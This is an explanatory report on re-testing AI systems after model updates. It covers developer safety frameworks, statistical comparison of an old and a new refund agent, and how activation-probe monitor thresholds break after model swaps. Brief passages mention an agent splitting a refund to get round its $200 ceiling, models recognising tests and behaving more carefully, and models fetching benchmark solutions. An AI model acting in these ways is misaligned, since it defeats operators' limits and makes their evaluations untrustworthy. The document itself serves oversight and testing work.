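OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most severe risks, covering biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages these risks.

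The two documents cover different levels of harm. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An update could therefore need attention under the governance framework even if it had no plausible chance of causing harm on the Preparedness Framework's scale.

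OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI has to test covered models before deployment. If coverage is unclear, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

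The framework covers incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is a little circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update to find out whether its capability has increased unexpectedly. The lighter tests could provide that measurement if OpenAI ran them on every update. According to a footnote, a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. That exemption has become less useful as OpenAI's models have improved, since it does not apply when the original model is High or Critical.

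In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said only that the company "will evolve" it, and gave no date. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 version is still the latest public one. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

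OpenAI already does more than the published text describes. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. By November, it required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before release to customers. These reviews can catch a dangerous change before the model reaches the public, but outsiders cannot yet compare them with a published rule.

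### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both once set numerical thresholds for testing models again. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Under version 2, Anthropic would fully assess a model when it had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

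Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports instead. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the measures it has taken against those threats. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model affects the analysis. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

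The old numbers were easy to check inside a company, but they measured training effort rather than risk. A simple change, such as giving a model a new tool, could have made it more dangerous without affecting effective compute. The newer wording can cover such a change, but it also gives the developer more room to decide that an improvement was not "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic's fixed reporting period limits that freedom, since the next report is due however the company judges its latest update.

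The table compares what triggers a new assessment, or a related duty, under each of these rules. A dash means the provisions described above do not use that trigger.

| Rule | Compute or capability growth | Elapsed time | Change of intended use | Incident | Weakened justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance | — | New intended purpose | Investigate and assess the risk; new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification | Unplanned change that affects compliance |
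| EU Code and OpenAI's governance framework | Material change in the model | Six months, with exemptions | Material change in use or integration | Serious incident; the Code adds near misses | Main trigger for updating a Model Report |
| California | New or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations | Yearly review of the developer's framework | — | Report to the state, usually within 15 days | — |
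| FDA | Change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | — | Major change in intended use | Separate rules on reporting and correction | Failed test blocks a planned change |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | — | Significant change in deployment conditions | — | Evidence that safeguards are not working as expected |
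| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months | — | — | — |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | — | — | — | — |

None of these rules separates updates by type and risk as finely as the UK government's draft table does. They also barely cover changes in the people around a system. For example, a company could halve the time its reviewers spend on each case without clearly triggering re-evaluation under most of these rules.

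### What OpenAI repeated for a small release

When OpenAI put out a minor release, GPT-5.1, in November 2025, it published a short addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI repeated its tests of disallowed content, image inputs and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and gave the scores beside those of the earlier models. It added tests on mental health and emotional reliance.

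OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of its safety measures. It carried over the High classification for biology and chemistry, along with its safeguards. In cybersecurity and self-improvement, where the earlier models had been below High, OpenAI tested near-final versions of the new models and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching that level.

This was a reasonable way to divide the work. OpenAI keeps some unneeded safeguards if it wrongly assumes that a new model is still High, but it may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs if it wrongly assumes that the model is still below High. It therefore made sense to retest the finding that a model was below High. But a near-final version is not quite the released one, so the object tested is different in Reynolds's terms, and someone has to explain why the last stage of training does not matter.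 Keeping the old safeguards also does not show that they work as well on the new model.

For GPT-6 Astra, a much larger release, OpenAI needed new tests as well as old ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company checked that the model's safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier testing and began a new round of attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built another version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The old benchmark would have been of little use for comparing Astra with its successors, because none of them could score higher than 100%.

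### Approving changes in advance

The main argument for advance approval is speed. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A company that updated its software every month and needed a new decision each time would have about three updates waiting. If one of them fixed a fault that affected older patients, those patients would wait months for it.

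Advance approval also makes the rules more predictable, which can improve safety. The company must choose its tests and pass marks before it knows how an update will perform. Without a plan, a team whose finished product gets a disappointing result may be tempted to decide that the test was too strict.

However, the company usually drafts the range of permitted changes itself, and it benefits from a wide one. Suppose the retailer writes a plan for the refund agent that covers prompt edits and the supplier's model updates. Staff will test each change on 1,000 fresh cases and release it if they find no more than 31 harmful errors, the top of the original confidence interval. An update that leaves the true error rate at 2% would pass about 99% of the time, but one that raised it to 3% would still pass about 62% of the time and would add 100 harmful errors a month. If each were a wrongful payment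 of $200, they would total $20,000 a month, minus any that the monitor caught.

With a limit of 20 errors, only about 3% of the worse updates would pass, but 44% of the harmless ones would fail. The team that releases updates will prefer a limit of 31 and will also want to adjust failed updates and try again. If the true error rate stayed at 3%, three attempts under the limit of 31 would give a better than 90% chance of passing at least once. A plan that looks strict can therefore allow a lot of deterioration if nobody limits the number of attempts.

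The FDA reduces this problem by reviewing the range before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own planned changes. In California, the developer chooses its definition of a substantial modification but must publish its approach. OpenAI writes the Preparedness Framework and decides whether it has complied with it.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was Critical and had sufficient safeguards for release, apparently without having published the update. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard to check this conclusion against. OpenAI did describe many of the safeguards, and it had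 delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen them, so the framework had some effect on a product the company wanted to sell.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. They define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to work without user involvement, and treat it as a choice separate from capability. On this view, a better model would not by itself justify raising the refund agent's $200 ceiling, and raising it would require new evidence even if the model stayed the same. The proposal would take the decision away from those who gain most from it, but it would need certifiers with enough access and expertise to test agents.

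Advance approval is easier to defend for narrow changes whose likely harms the tests can measure, such as retraining an alarm to reduce false positives, than for replacing a whole model, which may fail in ways the plan didn't anticipate. Before the team has an update to release, the retailer's finance department, which has to account for the losses, could set the error limit and the number of attempts allowed. This would provide some of the FDA's independence with little extra work.

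## How should an old and a new model be compared?

An error limit set in advance is useful only if the test compares both models fairly. Suppose the refund agent's supplier offers a new model that costs less and settles more requests correctly, and the retailer wants to know whether it also makes more harmful errors. The most reliable way to find out is a parallel run, in which the old and new systems handle the same cases during the same period.

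Before anyone sees the new model's results, the retailer should freeze the old configuration, write down what counts as a pass and rerun part of the old baseline. It can then run both systems on the same cases, inspect the cases where they differ and give the new system live traffic in stages.

### Preparing the comparison

Freezing the old system means keeping everything that could affect its results, so that staff can rerun it unchanged. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to test AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) recommends recording the model version and its settings, the exact prompts, the test cases, the tools and their permissions, and the versions of the harness and the scoring program. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to compare coding agents, adds a checksum (a short code calculated from a test's files) for each test, which changes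 if anyone edits the test.

The old model may be the hardest part to keep, since the supplier can withdraw it. The retailer would then have only the old model's stored answers to compare with, so it should schedule the parallel run well before the retirement date.

*ExecCritic* (2026) proposes settling the terms of the comparison before either version runs, including the exact cases, the main measure, the smallest effect that matters, the budget, and the rules for retries, time limits and technical faults. Nobody may remove or relabel a case afterwards. The paper includes no trial of the proposal's effect, but the rule on faults would prevent a team from dropping 15 difficult requests as technical failures because the new model timed out on them. Dropping them could make the model's error rate look better than it is.

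For the refund agent, the main measure is the harmful-error rate. The retailer also needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in that rate it will still accept. Suppose it chooses one percentage point, or 100 more harmful errors a month. If the monitor still catches 80% of them, 20 would get through and cost up to $4,000. The retailer has to decide in advance whether the new model's other advantages are worth up to $4,000 a month on top of the $8,000 it already accepts. It also needs to check separately that the monitor still catches 80% after the model swap.

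Jarmak recommends rerunning at least a sample of the old baseline before testing the new model. If the old system now fails on that sample, the comparison has lost its fixed reference, and the release should wait until someone understands why. This advice is untested. Suppose the retailer reruns 200 of its original cases on the unchanged old system. The system made four errors on them last year and makes 12 now, three of them on the same cases as before. With nine errors gained and one lost, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time, so something in the test has probably shifted. If the retailer had compared the new model with last year's record, it would have blamed the new model for the shift.

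A difference between old and new measurements may come from a change in the AI grader. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of several models, with the same prompts, to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A retailer's count of mistaken refunds could therefore jump after an update to the model that grades them, even if the agent had not changed.

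To check whether the grading has changed, staff can have the grader regrade last year's stored answers. The answers are identical, so any difference in scores beyond the grader's usual variation must come from the grader or its instructions.

### Giving each model equal effort

The retailer's staff may have spent a year adjusting the prompt to suit the old model. Running the new model with that prompt shows what would happen if the supplier swapped the models overnight, but not how well the new model could do with a prompt adjusted for it.

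The harness can also limit a new model's performance. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives examples of parts that developers add to compensate for a weak model, such as forced retries and nudges after an empty reply. A stronger model may not need these parts, and they can interfere with replies that were fine. The paper recommends listing them whenever the model changes, measuring each one with the new model and removing those that no longer help. This advice comes from practitioners who have not tested it in a controlled comparison.

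Some experimental evidence suggests that the fit between model and harness matters. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three coding harnesses. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. With a different model and a harder set of tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two harnesses. Someone who compared models only in OpenCode could easily have mistaken the effect of its length limit handling for a model's lack of ability.

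A fair procedure would give staff a fixed amount of time, such as five working days, to adapt the prompt and harness to the new model. They should spend the same time looking for improvements to the old system, or the new model may get credit for five days of ordinary maintenance. They should do this work on cases that are not used in the comparison. Jarmak warns that developers who keep adjusting a system to the same test turn that test into training material, even if the model never changes.

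When the question is whether a model could do something dangerous, testers should try hard to make the new model do it, even if they put little effort into testing the old one. For example, a more capable agent might discover that it can get round the $200 ceiling by splitting a $600 refund into three payments, and a half-hearted test that missed this would make the new model look safer than it is.

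### Reading the paired result

Suppose that both systems now handle the same 1,000 cases. The old one makes 20 harmful errors and the new one makes 26.

| | New system correct | New system makes a harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system correct** | 960 | 20 |
| **Old system makes a harmful error** | 14 | 6 |

The new system corrected 14 of the old system's errors and introduced 20 others. The error totals therefore differ by only six, but the result changed in 34 cases, or 3.4%.

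McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two systems that pass or fail the same cases. It uses only the flipped cases, because the other 966 don't favour either system. If the two were equally prone to error, each flip would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. The exact test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 20:

p = 2 × [C(34,0) + C(34,1) + … + C(34,14)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.39

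C(34,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 34. A result this uneven would occur about 39% of the time by chance, so the test gives no good evidence that the systems differ.

The operator also needs to know how large the difference could be. If b is the number of new errors, c the number of corrected ones and n the number of cases, an approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

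This gives a difference of 0.6 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to +1.7. In live use, the new system could make anywhere from about 50 fewer harmful errors a month than the old one to about 170 more. Liu and Han use a more careful method, the Newcombe interval, which gives a slightly wider range here.

Testing both systems on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because some requests are difficult for both. With separate samples, the retailer would have needed about a third more cases per system to get an interval this narrow.

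This advantage depends on both systems receiving the same cases. Jarmak abandoned one planned pairing because one system received an altered version of the code the other was working on. The refund agent could easily have a similar problem. If the old system's payment appears in the customer's account before the new system sees the request, the new system will refuse the request as a duplicate. Staff should restore the account to its original state before each run.

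### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can miss a large deterioration, so finding no significant difference is not enough to approve the new model. Suppose the retailer had used only 100 cases, and the old model got two wrong while the new one got seven wrong, including one that both missed. The exact test would give a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though the error rate had more than tripled. If a team approves every new model that shows no significant difference, it can also make a worse model more likely to pass by testing fewer cases.

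A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the whole interval lies below the margin. The refund agent's interval extends to 1.7 points, above the one-point margin, so the new model has not passed. It has not been shown to be worse either, because the test was too small to decide.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. With 10,000 cases and the same flip rate, an increase of 0.4 points would have an interval from about 0.04 to 0.76, so the new model would be significantly worse but still within the margin.

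An operator can estimate the required number of cases before running the test. If the two models have equal error rates, it is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / m²

where f is the share of cases that flip and m is the margin. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of passing a model that is truly as good. With f at 3.4% and m at 1%, n is about 2,700. The original 1,000 cases gave an equally good model only about a 40% chance of passing.

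That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 34 flips. Given the 95% interval for the flip rate, the required number of cases could be from about 1,900 to 3,700, which is why Jarmak advises adding some cases to the number estimated from a pilot. The assumption that the two models perform equally well affects the estimate even more. If the new model is actually 0.6 points worse, it is still within the margin, but the retailer would need nearly 17,000 cases for an 80% chance of showing that.

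Some researchers accept a 90% interval for this purpose, which raises the chance of passing a model exactly at the margin from 2.5% to 5%. Liu and Han do this when they report whether a difference lies within 2, 3 or 5 points. A 90% interval would reduce the number of cases needed for the refund agent to about 2,100. The retailer can reasonably choose either standard, as long as it chooses before the test.

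The organization shouldn't keep adding cases until the new model passes, because that gives the model unlimited attempts. It could instead run a fresh test of 2,700 cases, or plan two stages from the start with a stricter standard at each. Running both models on 2,700 cases produces 5,400 decisions, which would take 450 hours to score at five minutes each. But the two models will usually make identical decisions, and staff need to score a shared decision only once, so scoring would take closer to 225 hours.

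### Repeated runs, related cases and multiple tests

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, some flips would have happened even if the model had stayed the same. On 45 difficult coding tasks, Liu and Han found that changing the model flipped 26% of results in a typical comparison, while rerunning the same model with nothing changed flipped 13%. Before the retailer blames flips on a new model, it therefore needs to know how often the old model's results flip between reruns.

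Variation between runs can produce convincing false results. Liu and Han compared two harnesses on 445 tasks and found almost no difference in the first run. In the second, one harness scored 3.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Jarmak found that one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, but after three runs of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035. The standard test correctly accounts for the choice of cases, but it can't determine from one run how much of the difference would remain in a second.

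Jarmak considers three runs of each system a workable minimum. The analyst averages each system's results for each case, then compares the averages case by case. A request the agent handles correctly in two of three runs scores 0.67. More runs reduce the noise within each case but do not make the cases more varied, so running 300 cases 10 times cannot replace running 3,000 different cases.

Rerunning only the 20 new errors would save the retailer money, but it would favor the new model, because some of those errors were bad luck and will disappear on a second attempt. For a fair comparison, staff would also have to rerun the 14 cases in which the old model failed and the new one succeeded, because some of the old model's failures were bad luck too.

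Related cases create a different problem. Suppose the 1,000 cases are really 200 stories with five variations each. An agent that mishandles one version of a story will often mishandle the others, so the test contains less information than 1,000 independent cases. A common correction multiplies the number of cases required by

1 + (k − 1)r

where k is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With k at 5 and r at 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The refund agent's 1,000 cases are then worth about 450, the interval widens to between −1.1 and +2.3 points, and the retailer needs about 5,900 cases instead of 2,700. It would usually do better to write new stories than more variations.

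Testing many things at once also produces false alarms. If the retailer checks 20 product categories separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, assuming the checks are independent. Holm's method, which Liu and Han use, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. A simpler approach is to name one main measure in advance and use the category results only to choose which categories to test again on new cases.

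Requiring the new model to pass every test can keep a better model out of use unless each test is large enough. If the retailer sets a margin for each of five independent measures, and each test has 80% power, a model that is as good as the old one on all five will pass every test only 33% of the time.

### Inspecting the cases that changed

The flipped cases can show whether the 20 new errors are worse than the 14 old ones. If the old errors were wrongful payments of $20 each and the new ones are $180 each, the new errors cost $3,600 and the corrected ones save $280. Someone who does not know which model made each decision should review all 34 cases, since some may be scoring mistakes.

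The reviewer should also look for a common cause of the new errors. If 12 of the 20 involve gift receipts, the retailer could change the prompt or send those cases to staff. It would need fresh cases to check the fix, because almost any fix can be made to work on 12 known examples.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on judging deployed AI systems, propose a related way to find changed cases. Their drift statistic is

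D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome the system chooses, such as answering, escalating to a person or authorising an action. Since nobody has to decide which outcome was right, an operator could calculate D for thousands of live requests. Abbas and colleagues do not treat a high value as a failure, because the new outcomes may be better. They use it to pick out requests for inspection.

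D counts changes in outcome type, while the 3.4% in the refund example counts changes in correctness. If the old agent wrongly pays a customer $80 and the new one wrongly pays them $180, neither measure counts the change. If the old agent wrongly pays and the new one wrongly refuses, both may be harmful errors, so only D counts the change. The retailer could include payment size in the outcome type, for example by treating payments above and below $100 as different outcomes.

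Studies of real updates suggest that new models often fail on things their predecessors could do. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within families of open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. They call a case a "negative flip" if the old model was right and the new one is wrong. On a standard set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved, or at least 8%. For the refund agent, the figure is 20 in 980, or 2%.

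These were single runs, so some of the flips may be noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate noise from real change by asking each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions 10 times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but performance changed by more than run-to-run variation could plausibly explain on 21% of questions, improving on 11.0% and worsening on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with performance improving on 15.3% of questions and worsening on 12.7%. A user who saw only the average would not have known that Llama 3.1 was worse than its predecessor in physics, and Qwen 3 in law.

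The evidence for deterioration is weaker for Qwen than for Llama. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the number of deteriorations was sometimes similar to Qwen's but usually lower than Llama's. Comparing single runs was also an unreliable way to identify which questions had changed. For Llama, comparing one run of each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed.

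Both studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than those most companies now buy access to. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models, though only for grading search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 but was wrong on 5.7% of the judgements that 3.1 had got right. None of these studies measured refunds or any other live service, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how many regressions to expect. They are still a good reason to look for regressions even when the average improves.

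Operators would benefit from predicting which requests a new model will get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and how differently the two versions rated the same answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the versions helped more often on code, and no signal worked everywhere. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model fails on some requests that the new one handles well.

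### Harms too rare to appear in the test

Some harms, such as revealing one customer's address to another, are so serious that the retailer hopes to see none. If neither system does this in 3,000 cases, the comparison is a tie, but the true rate for either system may still be above zero.

The rule of three gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

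p = 3/n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At 10,000 requests a month, that still allows up to 10 disclosures a month. The retailer would need 30,000 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to one a month. A single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The evidence for the old model may be much stronger than its test score suggests. If it has handled 120,000 live requests in a year without a disclosure, and somebody would have noticed one, the upper limit on its disclosure rate is 0.0025%. The new model's limit is 40 times higher, although neither model has a recorded disclosure.

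The retailer can learn more from each case by writing requests designed to provoke the harm. If it writes 300 requests in which a caller tries to obtain someone else's address, and the new model never discloses one, the failure rate on such requests is below about 1%. If only one live request in 1,000 is of this kind, the overall rate is below about 0.001%, or roughly one disclosure in 10 months. The calculation assumes that the written requests are as persuasive as real ones and that the retailer knows how often real ones arrive. Both assumptions are hard to check, but checking them is usually more practical than scoring 100 times as many ordinary cases.

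### Models that recognise a test

A model can also do well because it has seen the test before. Jarmak says OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models could reproduce details of the solutions from a task's identifier alone. Internet access can have the same effect. In Liu and Han's early runs, some models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

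A model can score too high on test cases that were in its training data. This usually favours the new model, since its developer probably trained it on more recent data. The retailer's private cases are less likely to have this problem than a public benchmark, unless the supplier trains on its customers' data. Recent requests that neither model could have seen in training are safer still.

A model may also behave more carefully if it detects that it is being tested. Invented names, round numbers and customers with no purchase history are all signs of a test. If the new model detects these signs more often than the old one, it could do better in the comparison and then make more errors in live use. The retailer can make detection less likely by using real past requests with their full account histories, stored in the usual format. It should also check whether the error rate on live requests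 matches the rate in the test. A gap between the two would be a reason not to rely on the test result, though it would not prove that the model had detected the test, because live requests may be harder.

### Moving to live traffic

The retailer can begin with a shadow run, in which the old system continues to serve customers while the new one receives copies of live requests and decides what to do but cannot pay anyone. Both systems receive the same requests, so the paired methods still apply. At about 330 requests a day, the retailer would collect 2,700 cases in just over a week.

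A shadow run can't show how customers respond to the new system. If the new system asks for a photo where the old one asked for a receipt, nobody answers, and the conversation stops there. A shadow run also can't reveal faults in the step that makes the payment. To test either, the retailer has to let the new system handle some requests by itself.

The UK government's draft table for high-risk services uses stages of 5%, 25% and 100% of users. At 5%, the refund agent's new system would handle about 500 requests a month. It would make about 10 harmful errors at an error rate of 2% and about 15 at 3%, a difference too small to detect reliably. The first stage is better at revealing large or new faults. If a fault affects 1% of requests, there is a 99% chance that it will appear in at least one of the 500, but someone has to check the results to notice it.

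When the new system handles 25% of requests, the retailer can compare error rates again. It should assign requests to the two systems at random, because sending the new one only simple requests would make it look better. The two systems now handle different customers, so the comparison is no longer paired. If both had an error rate of 2%, the retailer would need about 2,050 requests on the new system and 6,150 on the old one to have 80% power against the one-point margin. Collecting them would take about 25 days, and scoring them all would take nearly 700 hours, about three times as long as for the paired shadow run. Most operators would do better to compare error rates in the shadow run and use the live stages to look for faults that the shadow run could not show.

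The retailer should also decide in advance which failures would halt each stage, such as a single disclosure of a customer's address or a set number of wrongful payments. It needs to keep the old system ready to take over until the last stage is complete, so the date when the supplier retires that system has to allow for the live stages as well as the test.

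## Do monitors and alarm thresholds still work after a model swap?

A new model can pass the parallel run and still make the monitor's alarms unreliable, because the operator chose the alarm threshold using scores from the old system.

How much a model swap affects a monitor depends on what the monitor reads. A separate classifier that reads only the customer's message gives the same score whichever model answers. One that reads the agent's replies may behave differently, because the new model writes differently. Monitors that read a model's internal states or its written reasoning depend most on the particular model.

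### How a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes probes as cheaper than a second model that checks the first, with little added delay. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

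s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

The z values are the internal numbers after rescaling, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. A developer trains the probe on labelled examples so that harmful cases tend to score higher than harmless ones. The monitor raises an alarm when s reaches the threshold T.

The probe's weights are fitted to one model. That model's successor may represent the same request with different numbers, so the probe's score can change even if its weights don't. A retailer that rents a model through an endpoint usually can't see the model's internal states, so to use a probe it would have to host the model itself or rely on its supplier.

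Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, so it does not depend on any threshold.

If an update adds the same amount, c, to every score, the cases stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But a harmless case now sets off the alarm if its old score was at least T − c. The table shows the effect on the refund agent, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

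| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | False alarms a month | Harmful requests missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.987 | 0.04% | 44% | 4 | 113 |
| None | 0.987 | 1% | 80% | 98 | 40 |
| +1 | 0.987 | 9.2% | 97% | 906 | 7 |

An engineer who checked only the AUROC would conclude that the monitor worked equally well in all three cases.

### What happened in 16 public updates

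Shire and Kim tested whether real updates do this. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze both. They then replaced the model with its successor and ran the same prompts again. They tested 18 combinations of an update and a set of prompts ("cells"), covering 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into those that set the threshold and those that tested it.

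The first phase covered seven updates, two of them tested on two sets of prompts, for nine tests in all. In six of the seven updates, a version trained to follow instructions replaced a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine tests, meaning that the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, an update to Mistral 7B, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the refund monitor would flag about 1,500 harmless requests a month instead of 100. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 125 hours instead of eight.

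For the second phase, Shire and Kim chose nine updates using a rule they had set before seeing any of that phase's results. Four were upgrades from one released instruction-following model to the next, and five were successive stages of training. The threshold failed closed after two updates and failed open after one. Its rate stayed between half and double the old rate after the other six.

After an upgrade from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model, the same threshold caught 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. If the refund monitor's detection rate fell in the same proportion, it would miss about 120 harmful requests a month instead of 40.

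AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. In all 10 cells that failed closed, the probe also caught more harmful prompts than before, so these failures created extra work for reviewers rather than causing missed harm.

Most operators should probably expect a failure rate lower than eight in nine. Few operators would replace a base model with an instruction-following one in a live service, and Shire and Kim chose the first phase's updates without a written rule. They also fed the models raw text in the first phase but mostly used the normal chat format in the second phase, so they do not attribute the difference between the phases to the kind of update.

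The four upgrades in the second phase are closer to what a supplier does. Two of them broke the threshold, in opposite directions. The upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 failed closed, but it only just counted as a break, at 2.25 times the old rate. The same upgrade failed open when Shire and Kim built the probe to read the last position in the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message. An operator therefore can't predict the direction of the error from the name of the update.

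Loosening the threshold isn't reliable protection either. The threshold failed closed or open in six cells with a 5% target, compared with 11 at 1%. But when Shire and Kim compared each threshold's error with the old model's own variation, they found damage in six of seven first-phase updates at 5% and in two at 1%.

An update intended to make a model safer can make a probe's alarm threshold less accurate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. For the same amount of training, the threshold's average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about 5.5 to 5.8 times as large after safety training as after general training. The error was largest after only 25 training steps. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, but they have not demonstrated this. They also ran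 each kind of training only once.

The extra false alarms may fall mainly on people who sound suspicious. Shire and Kim also tested 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and the share flagged by one probe rose from 5.3% to 48.0% after the Mistral 7B update. A customer who mentions a stolen card when asking for a refund could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

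An operator can check for this damage without labelling new requests. To set the original threshold, it needed a collection of requests that staff had confirmed as harmless. If it kept them, it can run them through the new model and count how many reach the threshold.

With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 1%, the count averages 10 but could easily be 5 or 16 by chance. Shire and Kim therefore propose a check that uses all the scores instead of only those near the threshold. It takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates the share that reach T from a bell curve:

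estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The operator calculates this rate for both models and investigates if the new rate is at least double or at most half the old one. Suppose T is 2.33, and the mean rises from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. The estimated rate more than doubles, from 1% to 3.2%, so the operator investigates.

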